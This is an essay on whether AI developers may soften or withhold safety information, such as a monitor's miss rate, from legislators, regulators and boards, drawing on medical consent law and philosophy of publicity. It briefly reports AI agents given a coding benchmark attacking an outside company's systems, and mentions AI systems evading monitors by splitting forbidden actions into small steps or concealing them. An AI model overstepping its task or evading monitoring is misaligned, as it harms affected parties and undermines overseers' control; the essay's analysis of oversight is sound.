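# The ethics of reassuring or withholding: what AI developers tell non-expert overseers about safety measures

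## Who oversees AI developers, and what can be kept from them

Companies that build advanced AI systems answer to legislators, regulators, boards of directors and their own senior executives. These overseers have the authority to question, limit or stop a developer's work. Most of them have to rely on someone else to judge a technical claim about safety, usually someone who works for the developer. These claims concern safety measures, which are anything meant to lower the risk from an AI system, such as a test, a filter, a monitor, a shutdown procedure or a written policy. Overseers' reliance on others raises the ethical question of whether people who understand a safety measure may ever tell an overseer less than they know about it. Similar questions arose long before AI, and most of the standards for answering this one come from medicine and political philosophy.

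### Five answers to one question

Take an invented case. A developer runs a monitor, a program that reads what an AI system does and raises an alarm when the system does something forbidden. A legislator is deciding whether the law should require a second safeguard, and he asks the developer's expert whether the monitor works. She knows that it misses a third of the test cases it ought to catch. She could give any of these answers:

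- Full disclosure: "It misses a third of our test cases, mostly ones where the system spreads a forbidden action over many small steps. Here is the test report. We don't know whether real misbehaviour will look like our tests."
- Simplification: "It catches about two cases in three and misses the rest."
- Softening: "It catches most of the misbehaviour we test for."
- Open refusal: "We have measured that, and I won't give you the figure in a public hearing, because it would help someone who wanted to get past the monitor."
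- A lie: "Yes. It has caught everything we have tried."

The softened answer is true, since two thirds is most, but it can lead to a different decision than the simplified one. A legislator who hears "two in three" will probably want the second safeguard, and would want it just as much after reading the whole report, but if he hears "most" he may picture 95 percent and leave the law alone. Omitted information is material if the listener might reasonably decide differently with it. If the speaker's softening succeeds, the monitor becomes a reassuring measure, one that raises the overseer's confidence by more than anyone has shown it to lower the risk.

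*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines honest disclosure as "true, as comprehensive as necessary, and without intent to deceive". What is necessary depends on the decision the overseer faces, which the expert has to know or guess in good faith. Telling simplifying from softening therefore takes more judgment than it seems to. If the missed third includes every case in which the system was deliberately hiding what it did, "two in three" is still accurate, but it misleads a legislator whose main worry is concealment.

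She can also withhold the figure without refusing to give it, by offering information the legislator didn't ask for, such as "We have had monitoring on every model since the spring." After an open refusal, the legislator knows that a figure exists and that he lacks it, so he can ask for a closed session, send his own investigator, or treat the monitor as unproven. Leaving the figure out gives him no reason to do any of this. A developer could also announce a practice of open refusal in advance and still use it, which bears on what philosophers call the publicity test.

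### The people who ask

Legislators can bind every developer by passing a law, but a single legislator can do little. In August 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 23 questions. As Stanciuc reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026), they also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, could make that happen. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December there was a voluntary accord between President Trump and the heads of the largest companies, along with several bills on matters such as independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, but no consensus on which ideas would survive. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will give them the power to call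 hearings.

Legislators have some experts of their own. Senator Maggie Hassan had the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly test four commercial chatbots, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

A regulator applies existing rules. The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its maker up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

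On paper, these powers go far beyond an American senator's. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and so far the Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply to a model in testing unless it gets out and affects the EU market. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was still assessing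 the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations in December or January.

Even a regulator with real powers, then, begins by asking the developer, which has the information. Martino Lena adds that some of what the regulator needs to know does not look like information. Developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as choices. In the invented case, a different choice of test cases might have given a miss rate of a tenth, or a half.

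A board of directors governs one company and can appoint or dismiss its chief executive. But directors usually have other jobs, and they see mainly what management shows them. The chief executive can delay a release with a single message, but he may be no better than a senator at telling whether a monitor works, and he relies on technical staff whose careers depend on him. He then briefs the board and legislators. An engineer might report that a monitor misses a third of cases. Her manager might then tell the chief executive that it catches most of them, and the chief executive might tell a committee that it works. The committee would believe something badly wrong, even if nobody meant to lie.

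A customer who asks about the monitor is also a non-expert, but he decides for himself and can buy elsewhere. Mei and colleagues write mainly about users, and they want disclosure that lets people decide for themselves whether a system deserves trust. An overseer decides for other people, most of whom will never hear the answer he got, and he has authority over the expert who gave it. Softening an answer to a customer may win the expert a sale, but softening it to a legislator helps her set the limits on her own employer's conduct. Medicine's rule of informed consent, under which a patient agrees to treatment after learning what matters to the choice, was made for people deciding about themselves, so it needs some adjustment to fit an overseer.

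### How a non-expert can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree, without becoming an expert himself. He distinguishes exoteric statements, which a novice can check, from esoteric ones, which a novice cannot. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't understand. Others he understands but has no way to test, such as "The monitor misses a third of the test cases." A legislator could understand that statement without any training in machine learning, but would only know about the missed cases if someone told him.

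Goldman lists five kinds of evidence available to the novice: the experts' arguments, agreement from additional experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, concludes that using any of this evidence as Goldman hoped takes expertise.

A novice who cannot assess the content of experts' arguments can still watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and hers go unrebutted, Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign that she knows more. At a hearing on AI, a senator could note which objections the developer's witness never answers. Levy replies that a practised debater will look more expert than a real expert who lacks the practice, and Goldman himself had warned about well-coached witnesses. The method also soon reaches its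 limit. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* reports that when the GAO published its chatbot results, OpenAI answered that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had made considerable safety improvements since. The reply is relevant and may be a good one, but a senator cannot tell without another test.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than their number suggests when some of them are repeating others. Suppose the legislator starts at even odds that the monitor works. One expert tells him it does, and he estimates that she would say so 90 percent of the time if it worked and 30 percent of the time if it didn't. She is three times as likely to say so if the monitor works, so his confidence should rise from 50 to 75 percent. If a second, equally reliable expert runs her own tests and agrees, the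 ratios multiply to nine and his confidence should reach 90 percent. If the second expert merely repeats whatever the first one says, his confidence should stay at 75 percent.

Goldman's general condition, for experts X and Y and a hypothesis H, is that Y's agreement adds weight only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Five employees who have all read the same internal test report therefore give an overseer little more evidence than one would. Levy objects that scientists routinely and properly depend on one another, and that only a specialist can tell when they do so too much. That objection is fair for a whole field, but it is less of a problem for an overseer who can ask each employee whether she ran her own test.

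Appraisals by other experts include degrees and professional standing as well as direct opinions. For AI, the scientific panel that supports the European AI Office could provide such appraisals. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. Levy objects that the novice then has to decide which appraisers to trust, which is the same problem the novice started with.

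To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI developer's expert has a similar conflict of interest when she describes a monitor that her employer built and wants to rely on. Yew and Judge (2025) argue more broadly in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies present evaluations and other safety techniques in ways that steer regulators towards voluntary standards under industry control. They do not claim that the techniques fail. Critics of the companies also have interests, and Goldman notes that an entire research community may overstate its evidence to outsiders when it competes for funding. An overseer should therefore discount what he hears, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

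Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can check today may later become one that anyone can check. For example, it takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Someone overseeing an AI developer can likewise check how the developer's earlier assurances turned out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been given a coding benchmark to solve attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and even people without training could then see that the agents had not kept to their task.

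Levy points out that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, not that the car needed them. Many AI safety measures present the same problem. If a developer installs a monitor and no disaster follows, the overseer cannot tell whether the monitor prevented one or there was none to prevent. Developers also control part of the record, since light federal regulation lets them decide when to report worrying behaviour, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

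Levy ends by saying that people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have to new sources. His pessimism is more justified for long public disputes, such as the one over climate, than for a single miss rate that the developer has already measured. Overseers face a different problem. Goldman's novice hears two experts who disagree, but an overseer often hears only one, because nobody outside the company has run the tests. If that expert doesn't mention the missing third, there may be no rival to raise it.

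### Reasons for saying less

People give five main reasons for withholding or softening information about a safety measure. The most common is probably that non-experts would misunderstand it. A busy legislator who hears that a monitor misses a third of test cases may think it is broken, and may not take in that this can be a good result if the testers made the cases as hard as they could. Mei and colleagues observe that different audiences need different explanations, and that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust.

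Another worry is that an overseer will understand a figure correctly but overreact to it. Writing in 2024 about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that the immaturity of AI evaluation "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (quoted in Yew and Judge). He was arguing publicly about a law, not defending secrecy. But someone who fears hasty laws has a motive to keep alarming figures from lawmakers.

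The danger may also come from third parties. Attackers can read what a witness tells a committee in public, and a precise account of what a monitor misses helps them evade it. Mei and colleagues accept that information about how a system works can help attackers, and they ask for a balance between disclosure and security without specifying what that balance should be.

Sometimes the developer does not yet have the facts. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. The Hugging Face attack left so much evidence that outside investigators, quoted by Axios, had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". A company in that position may prefer to wait until it can give an account it will not have to correct.

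The last reason is commercial secrecy. Competitors can judge from a miss rate how far a developer has got, the test cases may have been expensive to devise, and a customer who learns the figure may decide to wait for the next version.

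## Doctors and patients: when an expert may leave something unsaid

Doctors have long worried that the truth would confuse patients or frighten them into bad decisions, so for most of medicine's history they said little. The Hippocratic writings advise physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's condition, because many patients had got worse after being told. In 1847 the American Medical Association told doctors they had a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might discourage a patient, according to a report by its ethics council published with the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022). Informed consent has since replaced this tradition, but it does not by itself settle how much a doctor has to say, or who decides. Courts have looked to what other doctors would say, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what matters to the particular patient.

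### What other doctors would say

In *Bolam* (1957), an English negligence case, the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether this test also applied to warning patients about risks. Its judges disagreed, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

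Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test without exceptions. He thought choosing which risks to mention took professional skill, as surgery does, and that mentioning a risk could only put a patient off an operation the doctor believed she needed. He added that a judge would naturally want to hear all the risks of his own operation, and that a doctor would tell him if he asked.

Lord Bridge accepted the test with two exceptions. First, a court could still find against a doctor who left out a warning so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no prudent doctor would have omitted it. He gave the example of a 10 percent risk of a stroke. Second, a doctor had to answer a patient's specific questions about risks truthfully and as fully as the patient required. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide, and his view prevailed thirty years later.

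The professional standard has some merit. Doctors know better than patients which dangers are remote, and they can find out in advance what their colleagues usually say. When the Supreme Court abandoned the standard in 2015, it conceded that this would make the outcomes of lawsuits harder to predict.

### What a reasonable patient would want to know

An American court, the D.C. Circuit, had rejected the professional standard well before *Sidaway*, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, proposed to remove part of a vertebra, an operation that he later testified leads to paralysis in about 1 percent of cases. Canterbury said Spence told him of no risk. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after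 surgery Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. It was never clear whether the surgery, the fall or his original condition had paralysed him, and the appeals court sent the case back for a new trial. Spence later testified that he had warned Canterbury only of "weakness", according to Valley News. If he did, he understated the risk, as the developer's expert does when she says her monitor catches "most" misbehaviour.

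The D.C. Circuit held that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment in the patient's circumstances, as far as the doctor knows or should know them. It did not require full disclosure, which it thought unrealistic. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, but even a very small chance of death or serious disablement may be material.

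The court gave several reasons for not leaving it to doctors to decide what patients are told. There may be no real custom about what to disclose, and a habit of saying nothing could be mistaken for one. A doctor who testifies about the custom may only be saying what he would have done himself. Letting the profession decide what patients hear would also let it decide how far they can exercise their right to choose. The court added that it takes a medical expert to say how likely paralysis is, but that people without medical training can judge whether a 1 percent chance of it would matter to someone with a sore back.

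### What this patient would want to know

Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with insulin-dependent diabetes who was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers often have babies with broad shoulders, and she had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders stick. Doctors can usually free the baby. Shoulder dystocia causes a nerve injury to the arm in about 1 in 500 cases, and cerebral palsy or death in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

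Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, mentioned none of this, although Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that she thought the risk of grave injury was very small. She also said that if she told diabetic patients about shoulder dystocia, they would all ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interest. She had decided against a final scan because the earlier ones were making Montgomery anxious. The baby's shoulders stuck during the delivery, and he got too little oxygen or none for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy in all four limbs, which a caesarean would have prevented.

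The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test and found for the health board because two of its expert witnesses thought McLellan's silence acceptable. Lord Bridge's rule about questions didn't help Montgomery either, because the judges held that she had expressed a general worry without asking about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court found this reasoning "profoundly unsatisfactory". A patient who knows little about a risk cannot ask about it, so the rule was least useful to the patients who most needed the information. Many overseers are in the same position. A legislator who has never heard that an AI system can spread a forbidden action over many small steps will just ask whether the monitor works.

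The Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second half of the test comes from *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced a small risk of losing the sight of the other. Her surgeon had good reason to know that this risk mattered more to her than it would to most people, because losing that eye's sight would leave her blind.

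Under this test, a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because the risk's importance also depends on how the injury would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has. The judges wanted doctors to talk with the patient in a way that leaves her able to decide. "Bombarding" her with technical information or getting her signature on a form does not meet the duty. The judges considered the complaint that doctors lack time for this, and replied that the law has to make hurried doctors stop and talk.

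### Therapeutic privilege, and the fear of a refusal

Courts that require doctors to disclose material risks make an exception, called therapeutic privilege, when hearing the information would itself seriously harm the patient. The D.C. Circuit described patients who become so ill or distraught at the news that they can no longer decide rationally, or that treatment becomes harder. Even then, the doctor may have to tell a close relative. The doctor must also produce evidence that the privilege applied, partly because usually no one else has any.

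Spence said he stayed silent because a warning might upset patients badly enough to spoil the operation, and because it might put them off surgery they needed. The court accepted that the first reason could justify silence for some patients, but found no evidence that Canterbury was one of them. It rejected the second for every patient. When McLellan gave the second reason, along with her view that a grave injury was very unlikely, the UK Supreme Court rejected that reason too.

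Both courts argued from the patient's right to choose. A patient who refuses surgery after hearing a risk has used that right, even if she chose badly, so her refusal is not a harm caused by the information. An exception for likely refusals would also defeat the rule. Information is material when it could change the patient's decision, and a doctor who wants her to accept treatment has a motive to hide it. If that motive justified withholding the information, doctors would only have to disclose facts that could not affect her decision.

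McLellan could still have argued for a natural birth, because the Supreme Court said that a doctor should explain why she prefers one treatment once the patient knows the pros and cons of each. Lady Hale, one of the judges, doubted that McLellan's preference was purely medical. It looked to her like a judgment that natural birth was morally better. An expert who fears that someone will make the wrong decision may just disagree with them about what matters.

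The AMA's rules are stricter than the law. Except in emergencies, the AMA considers it unethical to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent. A doctor may spread bad news over several conversations, or put off part of it while the patient is in no state to decide, but should have a definite plan for telling the rest. The AMA's ethics council wrote in 2006 that delay is not justified merely to prevent a refusal or to keep up hope. It also noted that little is known about how often alarming information harms patients, which weakens the factual case for therapeutic privilege. It advises doctors to ask patients, before there is any bad news to give, how much they want to know.

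### Placebos and honest reassurance

A placebo is a treatment that the doctor believes has no specific effect on the patient's condition, which makes it the closest thing in medicine to a reassuring measure. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an asthma trial in which 46 patients received albuterol, which opens the airways, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or no treatment. Lung function improved by 20.1 percent with albuterol and by about 7.5 percent in each of the other three conditions. But patients reported 50 percent relief with albuterol, 45 percent with the placebo inhaler, 46 percent with sham acupuncture and only 21 percent with no treatment. A patient judging by how he felt could hardly have told the drug from the placebo inhaler, and he might have put off getting help when his airways were dangerously narrow.

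The AMA allows doctors to use placebos only with the patient's general consent. The doctor explains that trying several substances, including a placebo, may help them both understand the condition, but she need not say exactly when she is giving the placebo. She may not give one just to quiet a difficult patient. AMA delegates protested the ethics council's first proposed rule on placebos at such length that Patient Care Online inferred the practice was common.

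The AMA's rule covers treatments that the doctor herself believes are placebos. *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012) considers a stricter policy, under which she would have to defer to the medical community's consensus about which treatments work. The difference would also matter for safety measures. If an engineer sincerely overrates her monitor, she isn't deceiving anyone, but a legislator who believes her is as badly informed as if she had lied.

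*Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) tested doctors' assumption that placebos work only if patients don't know what they are taking. In a trial of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a randomly chosen group spent three weeks taking pills they knew were placebos. The others got no treatment but had the same contact with staff. According to *Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?*, the researchers spent about 15 minutes telling patients about placebos and said plainly that the pills contained no medication. At the end, 59 percent of the placebo group reported adequate relief, against 35 percent of the others.

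The trial was small and short, and it measured how patients said they felt. Everyone knew which group they were in, so disappointment among the people who got nothing may explain some of the difference. The researchers also told patients that placebos can be powerful, and that encouragement may have caused some of the relief. No group took placebos unknowingly, so the trial could not show whether openness had weakened the effect.

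Ballou, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2017), in *Open-label versus double-blind placebo treatment in irritable bowel syndrome*, planned a trial comparing open placebos, which patients know are placebos, with double-blind ones. Lembo and colleagues published the results in 2021. The two kinds of placebo did about equally well, and both did better than no pills. The double-blind group knew that they might be taking a placebo, so nobody had lied to them either. Spille, Fendel and colleagues (2023), in *Open-label placebos*, pooled experiments on people who were not patients. Open placebos had a moderate effect on what people reported (0.43 standard deviations) and no significant effect on objective measurements.

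A doctor can sometimes reassure a patient without deceiving her, and with a complaint like abdominal pain the reassurance can do her good, because feeling better is most of what she came for. An overseer's peace of mind doesn't benefit the public unless the risk is lower too. A developer could hardly expect a legislator to feel safer on hearing "We have no evidence that this monitor lowers the risk", and it would be a bad sign if he did. The asthma trial is therefore a better guide to reassuring measures in AI than the trials on irritable bowel syndrome.

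### Consent without full information

Courts mostly ask what a doctor has to disclose, but Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) focuses on what the patient does with that information. In their main sense of the term, informed consent is an autonomous authorization, which means the patient gives permission intentionally, with substantial understanding, and without anyone else controlling her choice. They distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court. A patient who signs a form she hasn't understood may have consented under those rules without giving an autonomous authorization.

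Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), thought that this approach set too high a standard for consent. People already have claims against one another, such as the claim not to be cut open or drugged. By consenting, a patient waives one of these claims for a particular purpose. She lets a surgeon remove her appendix but keeps her claim against his removing anything else. To do this, she needs to know what she is permitting and how it is likely to affect her, but she doesn't need most of the surgeon's other knowledge. Consenting to a procedure under one description does not mean consenting to everything that follows from it, so even a longer form would not get her consent to all of it.

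Manson and O'Neill also criticised the habit of treating information as a substance that doctors pour into patients, as if more were always better. Communication is something people do together, and it can fail even when every sentence is true. A speaker should be honest, accurate and relevant, and use words the listener can follow. She should also make her claims assessable by giving the listener some way to judge whether to rely on them.

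Suppose a developer sends a 200-page report on its monitor to a committee, which then approves the system. For Faden and Beauchamp, the committee has authorized the system autonomously only if its members substantially understood what they were approving. Manson and O'Neill would care more whether the developer had been honest about the few claims the committee relied on and had given it a way to check them. Their standard suits non-experts better, since a senator can find out whether an outside laboratory repeated a test even if he could never run it. Faden and Beauchamp could reply that substantial understanding need not be technical. A senator can understand that a monitor misses a third of test cases, and if the developer hides this in 200 pages, it has manipulated his choice.

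### From patients to overseers

Therapeutic privilege almost never applies in a legislature. It protects sick people from harm that the information itself would do to them, and learning a miss rate may annoy or embarrass a legislator but won't make him ill. If the figure could help attackers, the danger is to other people, so withholding it needs a different justification. A doctor who can't safely tell a patient something may have to tell a relative. Similarly, an expert who can't safely give a figure in public can give it in a closed session or to a staff member the committee trusts.

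An overseer decides for other people, which weakens the case for withholding in one way and strengthens it in another. A patient may choose not to hear the risks because the body is hers, but a director who tells the safety team to spare him the details gives up something that belongs to the people his company could harm. On the other hand, a patient's mistake mainly affects herself, while a legislator's affects everyone. An expert who softens her answer to head off a bad law can therefore say that she is protecting the public from the legislator, which is not paternalism in the doctor's sense. *Montgomery* offers little support for this argument, because the mother's choice affected her son even more than it affected her, and the court did not take that as a reason to tell her less. But a mother usually wants what is best for her child, and the expert may not trust the legislator to want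 what is best for the public.

The rule about refusals transfers best to AI, because developers often hope to avoid an overseer's refusal. McLellan gained nothing obvious from a natural birth and seems to have believed that it was better for her patients, whereas the developer's expert works for a company that would have to pay for the second safeguard. If a doctor's sincere concern for her patient does not excuse silence, a company's interest in avoiding a rule is an even weaker excuse. The D.C. Circuit's point about evidence also applies. A developer that claims disclosure would be dangerous usually holds the only proof, so it should have to show that proof to someone.

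The standards of disclosure lead to different conclusions about the invented monitor, which misses a third of its test cases. Under *Bolam*, the expert may say that it catches "most" misbehaviour if a responsible body of safety staff at other developers would say the same. If the legislator asks for the miss rate, the expert must give it under Lord Bridge's exception, but "Does it work?" is probably too general to trigger that exception. The D.C. Circuit's worry about custom is especially serious here, because AI developers have been briefing legislators for only a few years. If a few companies all say "most", that could look like the professional standard.

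An expert who says a safeguard catches "most" cases, when it misses one in three, does not meet the reasonable-patient standard of *Canterbury*, because anyone deciding whether to require a second safeguard would care about that miss rate. Saying "It catches about two cases in three" would normally be enough. Manson and O'Neill would want the expert to add who wrote the tests and whether anyone outside the company has repeated them.

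Under *Montgomery*, even the answer "two in three" can be inadequate if the monitor misses every case of concealment and the legislator has given speeches about AI systems that deceive their makers. The expert knows, or should know, that this worries him, so she has to tell him about the missed cases even if he doesn't ask. A colleague may care only about cost, and "two in three" might have been enough if he had asked her alone. But a committee hears one answer together, while doctors see their patients one at a time, so her answer has to be good enough for the member with the most reason to worry.

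## Deceiving people for the common good: the argument and its critics

An expert who softens her answer to a legislator to prevent a bad law deceives him for the sake of everyone else rather than for his own. Philosophers have defended this kind of deception since Plato, though they usually imagined rulers deceiving the people they ruled. The AI developer's expert would be deceiving someone with authority over her employer.

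### People who think they know better

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling the citizens of an ideal city that they all grew inside the earth and are therefore siblings, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers' and iron or bronze into everyone else's. He hopes that this myth, which translators usually call the noble lie, will make them care for the city and accept their places in it. Earlier in the dialogue, however, Socrates allows only rulers to lie for the city's benefit. He compares useful lies to drugs, which only doctors should handle, and says that a private citizen who lies to the rulers does something at least as bad as a patient who lies to his doctor, or a sailor who misleads his captain about the state of the ship. A developer's expert in front of a legislature looks more like the sailor than the ruler, because the expert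 is reporting to the people in charge.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, gave the argument its modern form in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He argued that some lies do more good than harm as long as few people tell them. But if utilitarians said so openly, people would start telling harmful lies too, and the general feeling against lying would fade. He contrasted this with celibacy, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. Sidgwick concluded that a utilitarian may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively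 secret".

Bernard Williams condemned this view as "Government House utilitarianism", a name that suggests colonial governors deciding what the people they ruled should believe. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought Sidgwick had gone even further, into "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because he wanted the secrecy itself kept secret.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Their case rests on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. An examiner who gives a desperate student a mark he didn't earn might do more good than harm if nobody finds out, but a lot of harm if other students hear of it and expect the same. If results decide what is right, secrecy can determine whether an act is right. To deny this, a critic has to say that people should sometimes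 accept a worse outcome just because they couldn't openly defend the better one.

On this view, the expert in the invented case is allowed to say that her monitor catches "most" misbehaviour if the legislator would otherwise make a serious mistake and will never see the figure. She might also have to keep saying in public that experts should never do this.

The economist Bryan Caplan used the paper against Singer. Singer had once argued that people in rich countries must give away far more than most of them do, and later promoted a target of roughly 10 percent of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan suspects that Singer never changed his mind and is hiding what utilitarianism demands because the truth would put people off giving. A more innocent explanation is that a modest target may raise more money. But someone who has read Singer's defence of secrecy can't find out which is true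 by asking him. If an AI developer's staff were known to hold the same view, legislators it briefed couldn't rule out deception by asking either.

### Rules that people could announce

Brad Hooker also cares about results, but he thinks right and wrong depend on the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and that people must be able to teach these rules openly and cite them to justify themselves to others. In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Hooker (2010) says that on their view, if we also judge each act of blaming or punishing by its own results, an act can be right even though other people ought to punish the person who did it. He notes that they accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances, so the dispute is about exceptions.

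If experts generally accepted a rule allowing them to soften alarming figures, legislators would soon hear of it. They would then not know whether "most" meant 67 percent or 95, and an expert whose monitor really did catch 95 percent could no longer convince them. But a rule that experts should openly refuse to publish figures useful to attackers would still work after everyone knew about it.

In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) argues against the usual reasons for thinking that moral principles must be public. A moral theory could be true and still do harm when people learn it badly. But an overseer doesn't need to decide whether all moral principles must be public, because he needs rules for the people who brief him, and he can't impose a rule on them without telling them what it is.

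Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known publicity test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it is incompatible with publicity. One sign of this is that announcing the policy would defeat its purpose. Kant's example is a large state that plans to annex a small one that divides its territory. If it announced this policy, other small states would unite against it. Kant had an ideal, rational public in mind, and he meant the test only to detect injustice, so a policy that passes may still be wrong.

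The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more powerful someone is, the more of his policies will pass Kant's test. A ruler whom nobody can resist, for example, loses nothing by announcing that he will execute rebels. The result also depends on how precisely people state a policy. Police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia will find nobody at home, but that hardly makes the raid unjust, and they could openly say that they carry out surprise raids. The expert could likewise pass the test by stating a policy more vaguely. "I will say 'most' so that the legislator doesn't require a second safeguard" clearly fails, but "I will describe safety measures in the way that leads to the best decisions" sounds harmless and could cover the same answer.

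As a repair, Luban suggested that if publicity would ruin a plan, this should count against the plan only when the people who would ruin it have good moral grounds. Mafiosi who flee a raid have no such grounds, but a legislator who requires a second safeguard on learning the miss rate does, because he is using his authority to protect the public. The expert might reply that the legislator would act out of confusion, and Luban would give no weight to opposition that comes merely from a taste for simple answers. But the expert then has to show that he would be confused, and she may know only that he would disagree with her.

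John Rawls applied publicity to principles of justice. He thought a society has strong reasons to prefer principles that don't depend on anyone's ignorance, make clear what people should do, and let them see whether others comply. One reason is that people can freely accept limits on their lives only if they understand why those limits exist. G. A. Cohen objected that justice sometimes requires only good-faith effort. In wartime Britain everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was. The encyclopedia entry replies that checking matters more when compliance demands more of people, because those who make large sacrifices need to know that others aren't exploiting them. If that is right, a developer that pays for a costly safeguard has its own reason to want overseers to check its competitors.

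Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) offers a test for individuals who are tempted to lie. They should first look for a truthful alternative. If they find none, they should examine their own conscience, then consult friends or colleagues, and finally ask whether their reasons would satisfy a public of reasonable people that includes those they want to deceive. Bok didn't trust the earlier stages alone because liars tend to overrate their own motives and underrate the harm they do, and their colleagues often share this bias. A developer's safety staff might sincerely agree that "most" fairly describes two thirds. That could be enough under the Bolam test, but Bok would also want to hear from people in the legislator's position.

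The weak point of Bok's test is that a would-be liar usually has to imagine this public herself. For deception that happens regularly, Bok set a stronger requirement, that people in a democracy be able to debate the practice openly and consent to it in advance, as they can with unmarked police cars. Drivers don't know which cars are police cars, but they know some are, and they can vote for politicians who would ban the practice.

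### Keeping secrets under public rules

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, turned this idea into a general answer to the problem of official secrets. Some policies that citizens want work only in secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for what they never see. Thompson's solution was second-order publicity, which lets officials keep the content of a policy secret only if the decision to do so is open to public justification. Citizens should know who may withhold information, what kind, and on what grounds, and they should be able to change those rules.

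In a Glomar response, an American agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists because even admitting its existence would reveal the secret. This seems close to Sidgwick's double secrecy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends it on the condition that the public can debate the permitted grounds and someone checks that agencies use no others. The practice itself is public. Similarly, an expert who won't give a miss rate in a public hearing can say so and cite a published security rule. If she says "most" instead, the legislator doesn't know that she has applied a rule.

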